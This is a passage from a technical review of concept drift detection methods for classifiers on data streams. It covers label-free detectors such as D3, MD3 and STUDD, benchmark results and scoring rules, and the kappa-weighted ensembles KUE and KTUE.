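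D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, tests all the features together. It trains a second classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones and raises an alarm if that classifier succeeds. If the second classifier is right on a share a of fresh examples, half of them old and half recent, the total variation distance between the two input distributions is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 0.60 therefore means a distance of at least 0.20, and this bound doesn't require counting combinations.

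Other methods test the model's predictions. In 2010 Indrė Žliobaitė proposed comparing the distribution of recent outputs with that of earlier ones, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Changes in features the model does not use cause no alarms, but the test misses a drift that replaces one kind of input with another that gets the same score.

MD3, by Sethi and Kantardzic, monitors how often the classifier is uncertain, measured as the share of inputs that fall near the decision boundary or, for a group of models trained on different features, the share on which they disagree. In their experiments, MD3 raised far fewer false alarms than tests on features and performed nearly as well as a detector that had all the labels. They describe it as tracking changes in p(y|X) indirectly, but it can do so only if the distribution of inputs also changes. It can also miss inputs that move to a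 region where the classifier is confident and wrong.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, address a problem at American Express, where a monitor has to test very large data sets at intervals and keep false alarms under control. Their method uses control charts, as DDM does, but without labels. It had more power to detect drift than earlier methods with the same amount of computation, and it takes earlier alarms into account. The limit on unlabelled data also applies to this method.

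### STUDD: watching an imitator

STUDD (Student–Teacher approach for Unsupervised Drift Detection) uses a second model that learns to imitate the first. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, describe the procedure:

1. The deployed model, called the teacher, trains on an initial batch of labelled examples.
2. The teacher predicts a label for each example in the batch, and a second model, the student, trains on the same inputs with these predictions as its labels.
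3. On the stream, both models classify every new example. A detector such as Page–Hinkley follows the share of examples on which they disagree.
4. When the detector raises an alarm, the system asks for the labels of the latest batch and trains a new teacher and a new student.

The student has learned to imitate the teacher only on inputs like those in the batch, so its imitation should get worse when the inputs change.

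The researchers tested STUDD on 19 benchmark streams, using random forests (averages of many decision trees) and batches of 500 or 1,000 examples. They measured κ over each stream and the labels each method requested as a share of the stream's length. They also calculated the average ranks, which compare ten methods on κ, with 1 the best. The other two columns are averages over the 19 streams.

| When the model retrains | κ | Labels requested | Average rank for κ |
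|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.41 | 11% | 7.82 |
| STUDD alarm | 0.47 | 21% | 6.97 |
| Change in predictions, moving reference | 0.48 | 31% | 6.58 |
| Change in predictions, fixed reference | 0.49 | 37% | 5.79 |
| Change in any feature | 0.55 | 83% | 4.50 |
| Rise in errors, all labels known | 0.57 | 52% | 4.34 |
| After every batch | 0.56 | 98% | 4.16 |

Of the methods that retrained the model, STUDD used the fewest labels but also had the lowest κ. Its κ was on average 0.06 higher than that of a model that was never retrained, and two fifths of that gain came from one stream of sensor readings, where κ rose from 0.11 to 0.60. The two had the same κ on nine of the 19 streams. The test on features did almost as well as the detector that had access to every error, but it raised alarms so often that it amounted to retraining after every batch.

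The 52% for the error-based detector is misleading because it counts only the labels used for retraining. In some streams this figure is above 100%, since retraining batches can overlap. The detector also needs the label of every example to compute the errors, so in a real deployment it would need all the labels, while STUDD would need about a fifth.

STUDD failed on Bike, a stream of bicycle rentals. It raised no alarm, and its κ was 0.02, the same as without retraining, against 0.33 for a model retrained after every batch. The test on features raised alarms almost constantly, which shows that the features had changed, so the limit on unlabelled data does not explain the failure. More likely, the student and the teacher, two random forests trained on the same inputs, responded to the new inputs in the same way and so kept agreeing even when both were wrong.

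The researchers also varied how many labels the error-based detector received and how late they arrived. STUDD did best relative to the other methods when labels were scarcest. When half of the labels were available, STUDD had the worst average rank, even if those labels arrived 4,000 examples late. Delay mattered less than the share of labels. In the 2026 benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, label-free detectors did well on some changes to the features and poorly on changes to the labels.

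### Is it the detector or the retraining?

κ can rise after alarms even if the detector did not find real drifts. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that detectors which raise more alarms tend to have better results, up to a point. One explanation, from *The Window Dilemma*, is that neighbouring examples in many streams resemble each other, so a frequently restarted model trains on data similar to what comes next, whether or not there was a drift.

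It compared D3 and other detectors with simple schedules on 11 recorded streams. A random forest retrained at regular intervals on all past examples had a median rank of 3, while the best combination with D3 had a median rank of 9. This gap reflects the learners more than the detectors, because D3 was paired only with naive Bayes and single Hoeffding trees. With the same learner, the best version of D3 ranked better than resetting at fixed intervals, with a median of 9 against 12 for naive Bayes and 9 against 13 for the Hoeffding tree. Every method received all the labels, so the experiment cannot show whether a detector reduces the number of labels needed, which is the main reason to use one that works without labels.

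### What labels cost

Sethi and Kantardzic estimate the cost of labels for a system that looks for hate speech among 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of them at a dollar per 50 tweets would cost $50,000 a day and require about 350 people.

Monitoring accuracy takes far fewer labels than that, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the stream. If the alarm level is three standard errors below 0.90, about 140 random labels are enough to detect a fall to 0.78 nine times out of ten. These labels cost three dollars at the same price per label, and they also reveal changes in p(y|X) that no label-free method can detect.

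In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) describe CDSeer, a detector of this kind that they developed for the telecommunications company Ericsson. CDSeer groups recent examples into clusters, experts label a few from each (at most about 1% of the examples), and CDSeer spreads those labels to similar examples. A second model trains on the result, and a standard detector tracks how often it disagrees with the deployed model. The design resembles STUDD, but because the second model learns from fresh labels, the two models can start to disagree even if p(X) has not changed. On Ericsson's own data, CDSeer's alarms were 57.1% more precise than those of an earlier detector that also uses some labels, and it needed 99% fewer labels. Spreading labels this way assumes that similar examples usually belong to the same class, which is doubtful for a fraud designed to look like an ordinary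 purchase.

Estimating recall on rare classes still takes many labels. Investigators would need to label 32,000 random transactions to estimate the fraud filter's recall with a standard error of 5 percentage points, which would take most of a year at 100 cards a day.

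## Tests of drift detectors on changes placed by the experimenter

Because recorded streams seldom come with a record of when they drifted, researchers have often scored detectors by the accuracy of a classifier that retrains at every alarm. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested this practice on artificial streams with 3 to 25 drifts each, using a sham detector that raised alarms at random and rebuilding a classifier at every alarm. Runs with higher accuracy had missed fewer drifts, but they also tended to have more false alarms, and alarms further from any drift. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable sign that a detector misses few drifts, but a poor sign that it raises few false alarms or that its alarms fall close to the drifts. To measure false alarms and delays, an experimenter has to know when the stream changed,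 which in practice means choosing when it changes.

### Two ways to place a drift

One way is to generate the whole stream. The SEA generator, for example, draws three numbers between 0 and 10 and assigns a class according to whether the first two add up to more than a threshold. Moving the threshold from 7 to 13 is a real drift. MOA can join any two such concepts at a position p with a width w. Each example t comes from the new concept with probability

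1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − p)/w))

Gomes and Bifet (2017) give an example in *Tutorial 5* with p = 50,000 and w = 20,000, and write that all examples come from the new concept once the window ends. By the formula, however, 12% still come from the old concept at example 60,000, and the share doesn't fall to 1% until about example 73,000. With w = 1, the change is abrupt.

Artificial streams are simpler than real data, so Cerqueira and colleagues altered real data instead. They shuffle a dataset to remove any drift already in it, choose a random moment between 50% and 80% of the way through, and change every later example in one of four ways:

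- In a label swap, every example of one class gets the label of another class.
- In a feature permutation, the values in each example move to different columns, always in the same random order.
- In a class-prior drift, a share of the examples of one class disappears.
- In feature filtering, every example disappears if its value for one randomly chosen feature is above the median.

For a gradual drift, the probability of altering an example rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a set width.

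The label swap goes in only one direction, so it merges two classes. On a two-class dataset, this leaves a stream with only one class, where κ is zero or undefined. Feature filtering is pure virtual drift, because the remaining examples keep their labels. It does not necessarily make a classifier less accurate, and when it doesn't, a detector that monitors errors may have nothing to detect. Artificial streams can have the same problem. In Komorniczak's tests, drifts in two common generators, Sine and Agrawal, barely changed the classifier's balanced accuracy.

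### Scoring the alarms

Suppose a drift starts at d_s and ends at d_e (the same moment if it is abrupt), and the experimenter allows a delay of up to δ_max. Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm between d_s and d_e + δ_max as a hit and any other alarm as false. Precision is the share of alarms that are hits, and recall is the share of drifts with at least one hit. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

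The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per fixed number of examples. Normalised detection time is the average delay divided by δ_max, so 0 means an immediate alarm and 1 an alarm at the deadline. The average leaves out missed drifts, so a detector that catches only the easiest drifts can look fast.

Studies differ in how they count repeated alarms for the same drift. Suppose an abrupt drift occurs at example 10,000, the allowed delay is 1,000 examples, and a detector raises alarms at 4,000, 10,300, 10,500 and 10,900. Cerqueira and colleagues would count three hits and one false alarm. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ignore repeats, which leaves one hit and one false alarm. Wang, Minku and Yao, in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, count every alarm after the first hit as false, which gives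 one hit and three false alarms. The share of false alarms under these three rules is 25%, 50% and 75%.

Iovine and colleagues also criticise an older summary score, the mean time ratio, which divides the average time between false alarms by the average detection delay and multiplies the result by the share of drifts detected. The score is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so the most reliable detectors may not get one. It also depends heavily on the classifier. On a stream with gradual drifts, DDM had the best ratio (29.6) when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, even though it missed 70% of the drifts. With a Hoeffding tree, DDM's ratio was 1.1, while CUSUM, a close relative of the Page–Hinkley test, had a ratio of 40.4.

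Their replacement is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that are not false, and one minus the normalised delay. In the example above it is 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A detection exactly at the deadline scores 0, the same as a miss.

### The 2026 benchmark

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets of 8,563 to 100,000 examples, including the electricity stream, the forest records, weather data and gas sensor readings. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and each kind of drift, abrupt or gradual, reshuffling the data and choosing a new change point each time. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree that kept learning, and the allowed detection delay was 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset.

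A detector's settings affect its score, so they chose the settings without using the test data. For each dataset, they tried 30 random settings of each detector on the other six datasets and kept the detector's best setting by average F1. The table gives the average F1 for abrupt drifts, with the average rank among the 14 detectors in brackets. Here ABCD monitors the classifier's errors, while ABCD(X) monitors the features.

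| Detector | Label swap | Feature permutation | Class prior | Feature filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 (1.1) | 0.61 (2.7) | 0.30 (3.9) | 0.24 (4.4) |
| STEPD | 0.33 (2.4) | 0.53 (3.7) | 0.28 (4.3) | 0.26 (3.4) |
| ABCD | 0.25 (3.6) | 0.51 (3.9) | 0.16 (8.0) | 0.11 (8.1) |
| ADWIN | 0.16 (7.1) | 0.27 (7.6) | 0.31 (4.1) | 0.24 (4.1) |
| GMA | 0.15 (7.3) | 0.13 (7.7) | 0.12 (8.7) | 0.10 (9.0) |
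| STUDD | 0.11 (9.6) | 0.27 (6.8) | 0.10 (9.9) | 0.17 (6.4) |
| DDM | 0.09 (9.9) | 0.02 (11.4) | 0.19 (6.0) | 0.16 (7.3) |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 (10.1) | 0.00 (12.9) | 0.06 (11.6) | 0.02 (13.1) |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 (13.1) | 0.98 (1.0) | 0.00 (13.1) | 0.02 (12.7) |

Most of these scores are low, which the ranks don't show. SEED was almost always the best detector of label swaps, but its F1 was only 0.37. It caught 58% of the swaps, and most of its alarms were false.

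The window in which an alarm counts as a hit covers about 5% of a stream on average, so about 5% of randomly timed alarms would be hits. A detector that raised an alarm after every example would have an F1 of about 0.10. GMA, which follows a moving average of the errors, comes close to doing that. It caught 97% to 100% of the drifts, with an F1 of 0.10 to 0.15. DDM's result on label swaps is no better than chance.

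ABCD(X) had an F1 of 0.98 on permuted features and zero on label swaps, which it cannot detect because the features stay the same. It also failed on class-prior drift, although making one class rarer does change the mix of feature values unless the classes have identical features. Cerqueira and colleagues wrongly attribute this failure to unchanged features as well. ABCD(X) also missed feature filtering, which removes half the values of a feature. It probably missed these changes because it raises an alarm when its learned compression of the features starts to fit differently. Permuted columns look nothing like the old data, whereas filtering and class-prior drift only remove examples and add no unfamiliar ones.

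#### Gradual drifts

Most detectors did worse on gradual drifts. With permuted features, ABCD(X) had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.76. SEED detected 87% of those drifts, compared with 93% of the abrupt ones, but only a third of its alarms were correct. With feature filtering, the highest precision of any detector was 0.11. That is not clearly better than alarms at random moments, which would have a precision of roughly 0.08 to 0.11 because the allowed window for a gradual drift includes the transition and is twice as long as for an abrupt one.

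The longer window also makes abrupt and gradual scores hard to compare. On the three artificial generators that Cerqueira and colleagues used as a further check, nearly every detector had a higher F1 on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones. On SEA, ADWIN scored 0.54 on gradual drifts and 0.04 on abrupt ones. GMA raises alarms almost regardless of drift, yet its scores rose from 0.16–0.19 on abrupt drifts to 0.39–0.45 on gradual ones, so the scoring rule probably accounts for much of the difference. Iovine and colleagues, who used other streams and their own score, found gradual drifts harder to detect.

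#### Settings

Tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors, though not SEED's. It accounts for much of STEPD's success. Page–Hinkley and EWMA (called ECDD earlier) did badly with both default and tuned settings, and Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that both have fundamental limitations.

For Page–Hinkley, the parameter search may be part of the problem. The software multiplies the running total of excess errors by a forgetting factor α at every step, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − α). Three of the six values of α in the search were 0.9 or lower, which limits the total to at most 10. The lowest alarm threshold was 30, so no alarm is possible with those values. If the error rate rises by 20 percentage points, the total can normally reach the threshold in only about four of the 42 combinations of α and threshold.

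Other results suggest that Page–Hinkley can work well in some settings. In a test on the electricity data, its F1 was 0.78 with OzaBoost, an ensemble method, where only SEED did better, but between 0 and 0.06 with the other four classifiers. Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors at default settings on 16 streams. They replaced the usual classifier with a simple one that divides the feature space into a grid and predicts the most common recent class in each cell. With this classifier, Page–Hinkley and DDM reacted slowly but raised few false alarms, and their overall scores were competitive. ADWIN detected the most drifts, and no detector was best on every measure.

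In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared detectors after trying to adjust each one to raise no false alarms on streams without drift. No setting in the search achieved this for DDM or EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors. Page–Hinkley needed a threshold so high that it missed every drift on SEA, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. These figures are rough because Oda used only ten runs for each kind of stream, but they show how much a detector's recall can depend on tolerating false alarms.

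#### What the design leaves out

Shuffling gives every example the same distribution until the experimenter introduces a change, and it removes temporal dependence. In the shuffled electricity records, the last label does not help predict the next one, and errors do not come in runs. The detectors' formulas assume these conditions. In the original order, errors come in clusters, so the benchmark probably underestimates false alarm rates on such streams.

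The main results also come from a single classifier. Cerqueira and colleagues report that detectors ranked largely the same across the five classifiers in the electricity test. That is true of the leading detectors, but CUSUM's F1 varied with the classifier from 0 to 0.60, and that of HDDMW, a relative of DDM, from 0.22 to 0.63. The test also swapped labels in two-class data, so one class vanished each time, an unusual kind of drift.

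Finally, the benchmark supplied every label immediately. In Oda's test, a detector that compares old and recent data, including their labels, needed 1,300 examples to detect a real drift when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they came 1,000 examples late and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. If labels in the benchmark came 2,500 examples late, every abrupt drift that an error-based detector caught would therefore count as a miss. At 180,000 card transactions a day, 2,500 examples is 20 minutes. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Weigert Cassales and colleagues, 2026) surveys and tests detectors with late or missing labels.

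### When one class is rare

Wang and colleagues tested three detectors designed for classes of unequal size: DDM-OCI, Linear Four Rates, and PAUC-PH. PAUC-PH applies the Page–Hinkley test to the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. Each stream had 3,000 examples and came from one of two generators, SEA or SINE1. SINE1 separates the classes with a sine curve. The drift began at example 1,501 and was either abrupt or spread over 500 examples.

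The classifier was an ensemble of 15 small neural networks. One version trained on the stream as it came, and the other oversampled, training more often on examples of the rare class. The table shows the share of runs in which each detector raised an alarm after an abrupt drift on SINE1, without and with oversampling. The rare class grew from 10% to 90% of the stream in the first row and stayed at 10% in the other two.

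| What changed | DDM-OCI | Linear Four Rates | PAUC-PH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class shares | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Features of the common class | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 4% / 0% |
| Rule that defines the classes (reversed) | 0% / 97% | 0% / 91% | 100% / 2% |

Without oversampling, the ensemble never recognised the rare class when it made up 10% of the stream. Recall on that class was already zero before the drift, so DDM-OCI and Linear Four Rates had no fall to detect. Oversampling raised recall, and both detectors then worked. On the reversed rule, PAUC-PH did worse with oversampling, which Wang and colleagues suggest was because oversampling made the fall in AUC smaller. The same detector can therefore find nearly every drift or almost none, depending on how the classifier is trained.

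The 100% scores are weaker evidence than they look because any alarm in the last 1,500 examples counted as a hit. Linear Four Rates raised about 25 false alarms per run when the class shares changed, and alarms at that rate would almost certainly produce a hit by chance.

The false alarms also did harm, because every alarm reset the ensemble. After the class shares changed on SINE1, the oversampling ensemble had a G-mean of 0.83 with no detector, 0.19 with DDM-OCI and 0.22 with Linear Four Rates. Even when the rule changed on SEA, where resetting might have helped, the G-mean was 0.53 with no detector, 0.31 with DDM-OCI and 0.14 with Linear Four Rates. The streams are too short to show whether resetting can help. When the rule was reversed on SINE1, DDM-OCI took 1,166 examples on average to detect the change, which left the new model about 330 examples to learn from, about 33 of them from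 the rare class.

### Drift in part of the data

A drift can also be hard to detect because it affects only some of the examples. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) generated 2,760 streams, each with 100,000 examples and 2 to 10 classes. All but 24 contained one drift, which changed one or more classes. Local drifts changed less than half of an affected class's distribution, and global drifts changed all of it. The classifier was again a Hoeffding tree, and an alarm within 5,000 examples of the drift counted as a hit.

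On the 24 streams without drift, DDM raised 2.7 false alarms on average, ADWIN 3.8 and Page–Hinkley 12.5. STEPD, one of the two best detectors in the 2026 benchmark, raised 4,628, and EDDM raised a false alarm on almost two thirds of all examples.

On the streams with drift, ADWIN and Page–Hinkley had the best F1 scores, at only 0.12 and 0.10. Aguiar and Cano counted at most one hit per stream, so dividing recall by precision gives the average number of alarms per stream. An alarm can count as a hit only within a window covering 5% of the stream, so at least one of n alarms raised at random moments would fall in it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. HDDM and RDDM in this table are variants of DDM, and KSWIN applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to two windows.

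| Detector | Alarms per stream | Drifts hit | Hits expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 4.7 | 35% | 21% |
| Page–Hinkley | 13.9 | 72% | 51% |
| KSWIN | 12.8 | 43% | 48% |
| HDDM | 46 | 77% | 91% |
| RDDM | 29 | 26% | 78% |
| DDM | 3.0 | 5% | 14% |

Only ADWIN, Page–Hinkley and FHDDM clearly beat chance here. FHDDM, a detector based on Hoeffding's inequality that Aguiar and Cano (2024) added in the published version, hit 62% of drifts, against about 50% expected by chance. The chance level is calculated on the assumption that alarms are spread evenly over the stream, so it is overstated if they cluster, for example early on while the tree is still learning.

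The coding of the input, rather than clustering, may explain why DDM and its variants did so much worse than chance. According to the formula in the paper, the detectors received a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each error. DDM signals drift when the share of 1s rises, because 1s normally stand for errors. If the code follows the formula and nothing reverses the values later, DDM was set up to signal drift when accuracy rose. ADWIN reacts to changes in both directions, so the coding would not affect it.

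Local drifts were harder to detect than global ones. When a single class changed, ADWIN's hit rate was 22% for local drifts, barely above the 19% expected by chance, and 39% for global ones. When several classes changed, the rates were 30% and 43%. Page–Hinkley's hit rates for local and global drifts were 64% and 76% with one class, and 71% and 76% with several. In the streams built from clusters of points, ADWIN detected 58% of the drifts in which a new class appeared, with an average delay of about 1,100 examples. When all the clusters of one class moved, it detected 21%, with an average delay of about 2,900.

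Aguiar and Cano also measured how responding to ADWIN's alarms affects a classifier's accuracy. On streams with a local drift in one class, a Hoeffding tree that kept learning without being replaced had an average accuracy of 66.9%. Replacing the whole tree at every alarm reduced this to 50.1%. The drop in accuracy was smallest, at 13 percentage points, when the drift was global and affected several classes. An adaptive version of the tree, in which each branch has its own detector and an alarm replaces only that branch, was 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary tree in all four categories of drift.

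## Experiments in which kappa triggers or weights a model's adaptation

Aguiar and Cano's trees lost accuracy when the whole model was replaced at every alarm, so how a system responds to drift matters as much as whether it detects it. Some researchers use kappa in that response. They either compute κ between two classifiers and raise an alarm when the agreement changes, or use each model's κ against the true labels to set its vote in an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

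### Agreement between two classifiers as an alarm

Cohen designed kappa for two judges, neither of whom has to be right. Mahdi, Pardede and Ali (2021), in *KAPPA as Drift Detector in Data Stream Mining*, put two classifiers in the place of the judges and use a change in their agreement as the sign of drift. The idea grew out of an earlier detector, DMDDM, which Mahdi and others introduced in *Diversity measure as a new drift detection method in data streaming* (2020). A review by Mahdi, Bevinakoppa and Singh (2025), *Diversity Measure for Drift Detection in Data Streams*, describes how DMDDM works:

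1. Two different classifiers predict the label of each new example.
2. When the true label arrives, the detector records a 1 if exactly one of them was right, and a 0 otherwise.
3. It averages these values with a fading factor.
4. The Page–Hinkley test follows the average and raises an alarm when it has risen too far.

κ differs from this count because its correction for chance makes it sensitive to the class mix. If two classifiers agree on 90% of examples and each predicts both classes equally often, κ between them is 0.80. If they still agree on 90% but each predicts the rare class only 5% of the time, κ is −0.05. A detector based on κ can therefore react to class-prior drift when the rate of disagreement has not changed.

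Mahdi, Pardede and Ali compared their detector with DMDDM on artificial streams, measuring detection delay, drifts found and mean accuracy. This comparison can show which measure of agreement works better, but not whether agreement is a better signal than errors. The best evidence on that question is in *Fast Reaction to Sudden Concept Drift in the Absence of Class Labels* (Mahdi, Pardede and colleagues, 2020), which tested DMDDM-S, a variant for streams with missing labels. DMDDM-S used a Hoeffding tree and a perceptron, a simple linear model, while the other detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree. The streams were Sine1, Sine2 (which uses a different curve) and Mixed, which has two numeric and two yes/no features. The two classes swapped labels every 20,000 examples, four times per stream. The table gives the average delay in examples and the mean accuracy.

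| Detector | Sine1 | Sine2 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMDDM-S | 36 / 86.6% | 24 / 78.3% | 36 / 83.2% |
| STEPD | 27 / 87.0% | 33 / 79.9% | 29 / 83.4% |
| SEED | 58 / 87.0% | 62 / 79.7% | 60 / 83.3% |
| DDM | 196 / 66.6% | 209 / 77.4% | 215 / 69.8% |

DMDDM-S, STEPD and SEED found all four drifts on every stream. DMDDM-S was faster than STEPD only on Sine2, and its accuracy was slightly lower on all three streams. Its clearest advantage is memory, since it needs 168 bytes and STEPD needs 936.

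### What agreement can miss

With two classes, exactly one of two classifiers is right whenever their predictions differ, whatever the true label is. DMDDM would therefore record the same 1s and 0s in step 2 without the labels. This explains how DMDDM-S can work without labels, but it also means that the limit on unlabelled data applies to DMDDM.

Suppose two frozen classifiers both correctly classify 90% of each class on a balanced stream, and the labels then swap, as they do on Sine1. Each classifier's κ against the truth falls from 0.80 to −0.80, but κ between the two classifiers stays the same because their predictions do not change. The short delays in the table must therefore come from the models' continued training. Both learned the new labels, presumably at different speeds, and disagreed in the meantime.

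Two fraud filters trained before the charity scheme began would likewise both miss it and still agree with each other. Agreement is most useful when the two models differ enough to make different errors, but such models also disagree more often when nothing is wrong.

Mahdi, Bevinakoppa and Singh report that detectors of this kind have a higher false alarm rate because they are sensitive to their settings. Raising DMDDM's threshold from 100 to 200 or 300 reduces the false alarms but risks late or missed detections. Step 3 may be part of the cause, because a fading average, like windowed κ, gives the Page–Hinkley test values that are not independent.

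The same three researchers compared eleven detectors on four artificial streams in *Multi-Criteria Analysis of Concept Drift Detection Algorithms* (2025). They combined seven measures, including delay, false alarms, memory and accuracy, into one weighted score. DMDDM and SeqDrift did best on three streams and ADWIN on the fourth. SeqDrift, which compares a set of new values with a set of old and new ones, ranked high despite being one of the slowest to detect drift, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights.

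Their review also covers two newer methods. DMODD extends the idea to more than two classes by tracking the share of examples on which two classifiers predict the same class. This share is the p in the formula for κ, without the correction for chance. HBBE combines DMODD with an ensemble. After an alarm, it trains a new classifier on the latest examples, which replaces the weakest member if the ensemble is full. HBBE was among the most accurate methods in their tests, but its weighted score was 0.55, against 0.93 for Dynamic Weighted Majority, an older and much lighter ensemble.

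### How the Kappa Updated Ensemble works

Cano and Krawczyk (2019), in *Kappa Updated Ensemble for drifting data stream mining*, use κ in its usual sense, as a comparison between predictions and true labels. Their ensemble, KUE, consists of ten Hoeffding trees and processes the stream in chunks of 1,000 examples:

1. **Feature subsets.** For each tree, KUE draws a random number r between 1 and the number of features, then picks r features at random. The tree uses only those.
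2. **Training.** Every tree trains on each new chunk. It gives each example a random weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so it skips about 37% of the examples and counts others two or more times.
3. **Weighting.** KUE computes each tree's κ on the latest chunk. This is the tree's weight until the next chunk arrives.
4. **Replacement.** KUE trains one new tree on the latest chunk, with a new feature subset. If its κ is higher than that of the weakest tree, it takes that tree's place.
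5. **Voting and abstention.** To classify an example, KUE multiplies each tree's class probabilities by its κ, adds them up and picks the class with the highest total. Trees with a κ below 0 abstain. If all of them do, KUE picks a class at random, in proportion to the class frequencies.

The feature subsets protect the ensemble against drift in individual features. With eight features, a tree uses any given one with probability 9/16. If that feature drifts, an average of about 4.4 of the ten trees are unaffected, and their κ should stay about the same while the κ of the other trees falls.

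Weighting trees by κ instead of accuracy can change an ensemble's predictions when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 examples in a chunk belong to the rare class. Seven trees always predict the common class and have an accuracy of 0.90 and a κ of 0. The other three correctly flag 60 of the 100 rare examples and wrongly flag 30 common ones, for an accuracy of 0.93 and a κ of 0.59. With accuracy as the weight, the seven trees outvote the three by 6.3 to 2.8, and the ensemble never predicts the rare class. With κ, the totals are 0 and 1.8, so the three better trees determine the ensemble's prediction.

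The published procedure has two weaknesses. KUE trains each tree on a chunk and then measures its κ on that same chunk, which favours trees that overfit. This probably matters little for Hoeffding trees, which split cautiously. The second weakness is more serious for rare events. If a chunk contains only one class, every κ is 0 or undefined, so every class gets a total of 0 in the next vote. The random rule doesn't help, because it applies only when all the κs are negative. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 13.5% of chunks would contain only one class.

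### KUE against other ensembles

Cano and Krawczyk compared KUE with 15 other ensembles on 60 ordinary streams and 33 imbalanced ones. The table shows the four strongest competitors on the ordinary streams. OBAD and leveraging bagging both train their trees on randomly weighted examples and use ADWIN to detect drift. The adaptive random forest does the same and also uses random feature subsets. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble (AUE2) weights its trees by their accuracy. The p-values come from Wilcoxon tests comparing each method's κ with KUE's.

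| Ensemble | κ, ordinary streams | p | κ, imbalanced streams | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUE | 0.76 | | 0.70 | |
| OBAD | 0.74 | 0.019 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0.74 | 0.012 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| AUE2 | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.0002 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.73 | 0.00004 | 0.63 | 0.0004 |

KUE had the highest average in both groups and trained quickly, taking 0.06 seconds per chunk of an ordinary stream, compared with 0.27 for OBAD and 1.54 for leveraging bagging. But on the imbalanced streams, where κ weights should help most, its lead over OBAD and leveraging bagging, neither of which uses κ, was not significant.

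Most of KUE's lead over OBAD comes from a few streams, and on the imbalanced streams it comes entirely from two. One is an Agrawal stream with 100 common examples for every rare one, on which KUE had a κ of 0.66 and OBAD 0.04. The other is a version of a poker-hand dataset. On the remaining 31 imbalanced streams, KUE and OBAD had practically the same average κ. The Agrawal result fits the voting example above, but on an RBF-generator stream with the same 100:1 ratio, OBAD had a κ of 0.69 and KUE 0.64.

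### How much of the gain comes from kappa

Among the ensembles that weight by accuracy, AUE2 is the most similar to KUE. KUE's accuracy on the ordinary streams was 2.2 percentage points higher on average, but about 70% of that gap comes from one stream of sensor readings with 58 classes, where AUE2 scored 3.6% and KUE 98.0%. Accuracy weights are unlikely to be the cause of AUE2's low score, because AUE1, an earlier version of AUE2 that also uses them, scored 98.0% as well. Without this stream, KUE's average lead is about 0.7 points. Two thirds of KUE's lead over AUE2 on the imbalanced streams comes from four of the 33, which use the same sensor data.

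Comparing KUE with AUE2 cannot isolate the effect of κ, because KUE also differs in its feature subsets, its random example weights and its rule for admitting new trees. An ablation, which removes one part at a time, is a better test. Cano and Krawczyk made four reduced versions of KUE: one with accuracy in place of κ, one without abstention, one without feature subsets and one whose trees did not keep learning. They tested these versions on five artificial streams with drift, produced by the Agrawal, Hyperplane, RBF and SEA generators.

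The full version was never worse than a reduced one. Continued learning, which most of the other ensembles also have, made the biggest difference, followed by feature subsets and κ weights. Abstention rarely mattered, although it helped on the Agrawal streams. Cano and Krawczyk present these results as curves without averages, so the order of the gains is clearer than how much κ adds.

The KUE experiments also varied two settings on all 93 streams. Training up to ten new trees per chunk instead of one brought no significant gain but took much longer. Drawing the size of each feature subset at random worked better than any fixed size. Together with the replacement rule, this makes KUE a slow random search for useful features, scored by κ. Accuracy would probably work nearly as well as the score when the classes are about equally common, because the two measures then rank trees similarly.

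### Votes weighted by κ_per

KUE was the most accurate of the 16 ensembles on the electricity stream, at 76.9%, but always predicting the previous example's label is right about 85% of the time. KUE updates its trees only once per 1,000 examples, so it cannot follow short runs of the same label, and κ does not penalise this.

Wares (2023), in *Towards Handling Temporal Dependence in Concept Drift Streams*, proposed weighting the votes by κ_per instead. The resulting Kappa-Temporal Updated Ensemble (KTUE) outperformed some leading ensembles on streams with and without temporal dependence.

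Within a chunk, κ_per ranks the trees exactly as accuracy does, because p_per is the same for every tree. The two measures differ only in which accuracy gets a weight of zero and how far apart the weights are. If p_per is 0.85, trees with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 have weights of 0.33 and 0.20, while a tree with 77% accuracy has a κ_per of −0.53. On a stream like the electricity data, every tree could have a negative κ_per. KUE's rule when all the weights are negative is to pick a class at random by class frequency, which would be right only about 51% of the time on that data. A κ_per ensemble therefore needs a different fallback, and the obvious one is to repeat the last label.

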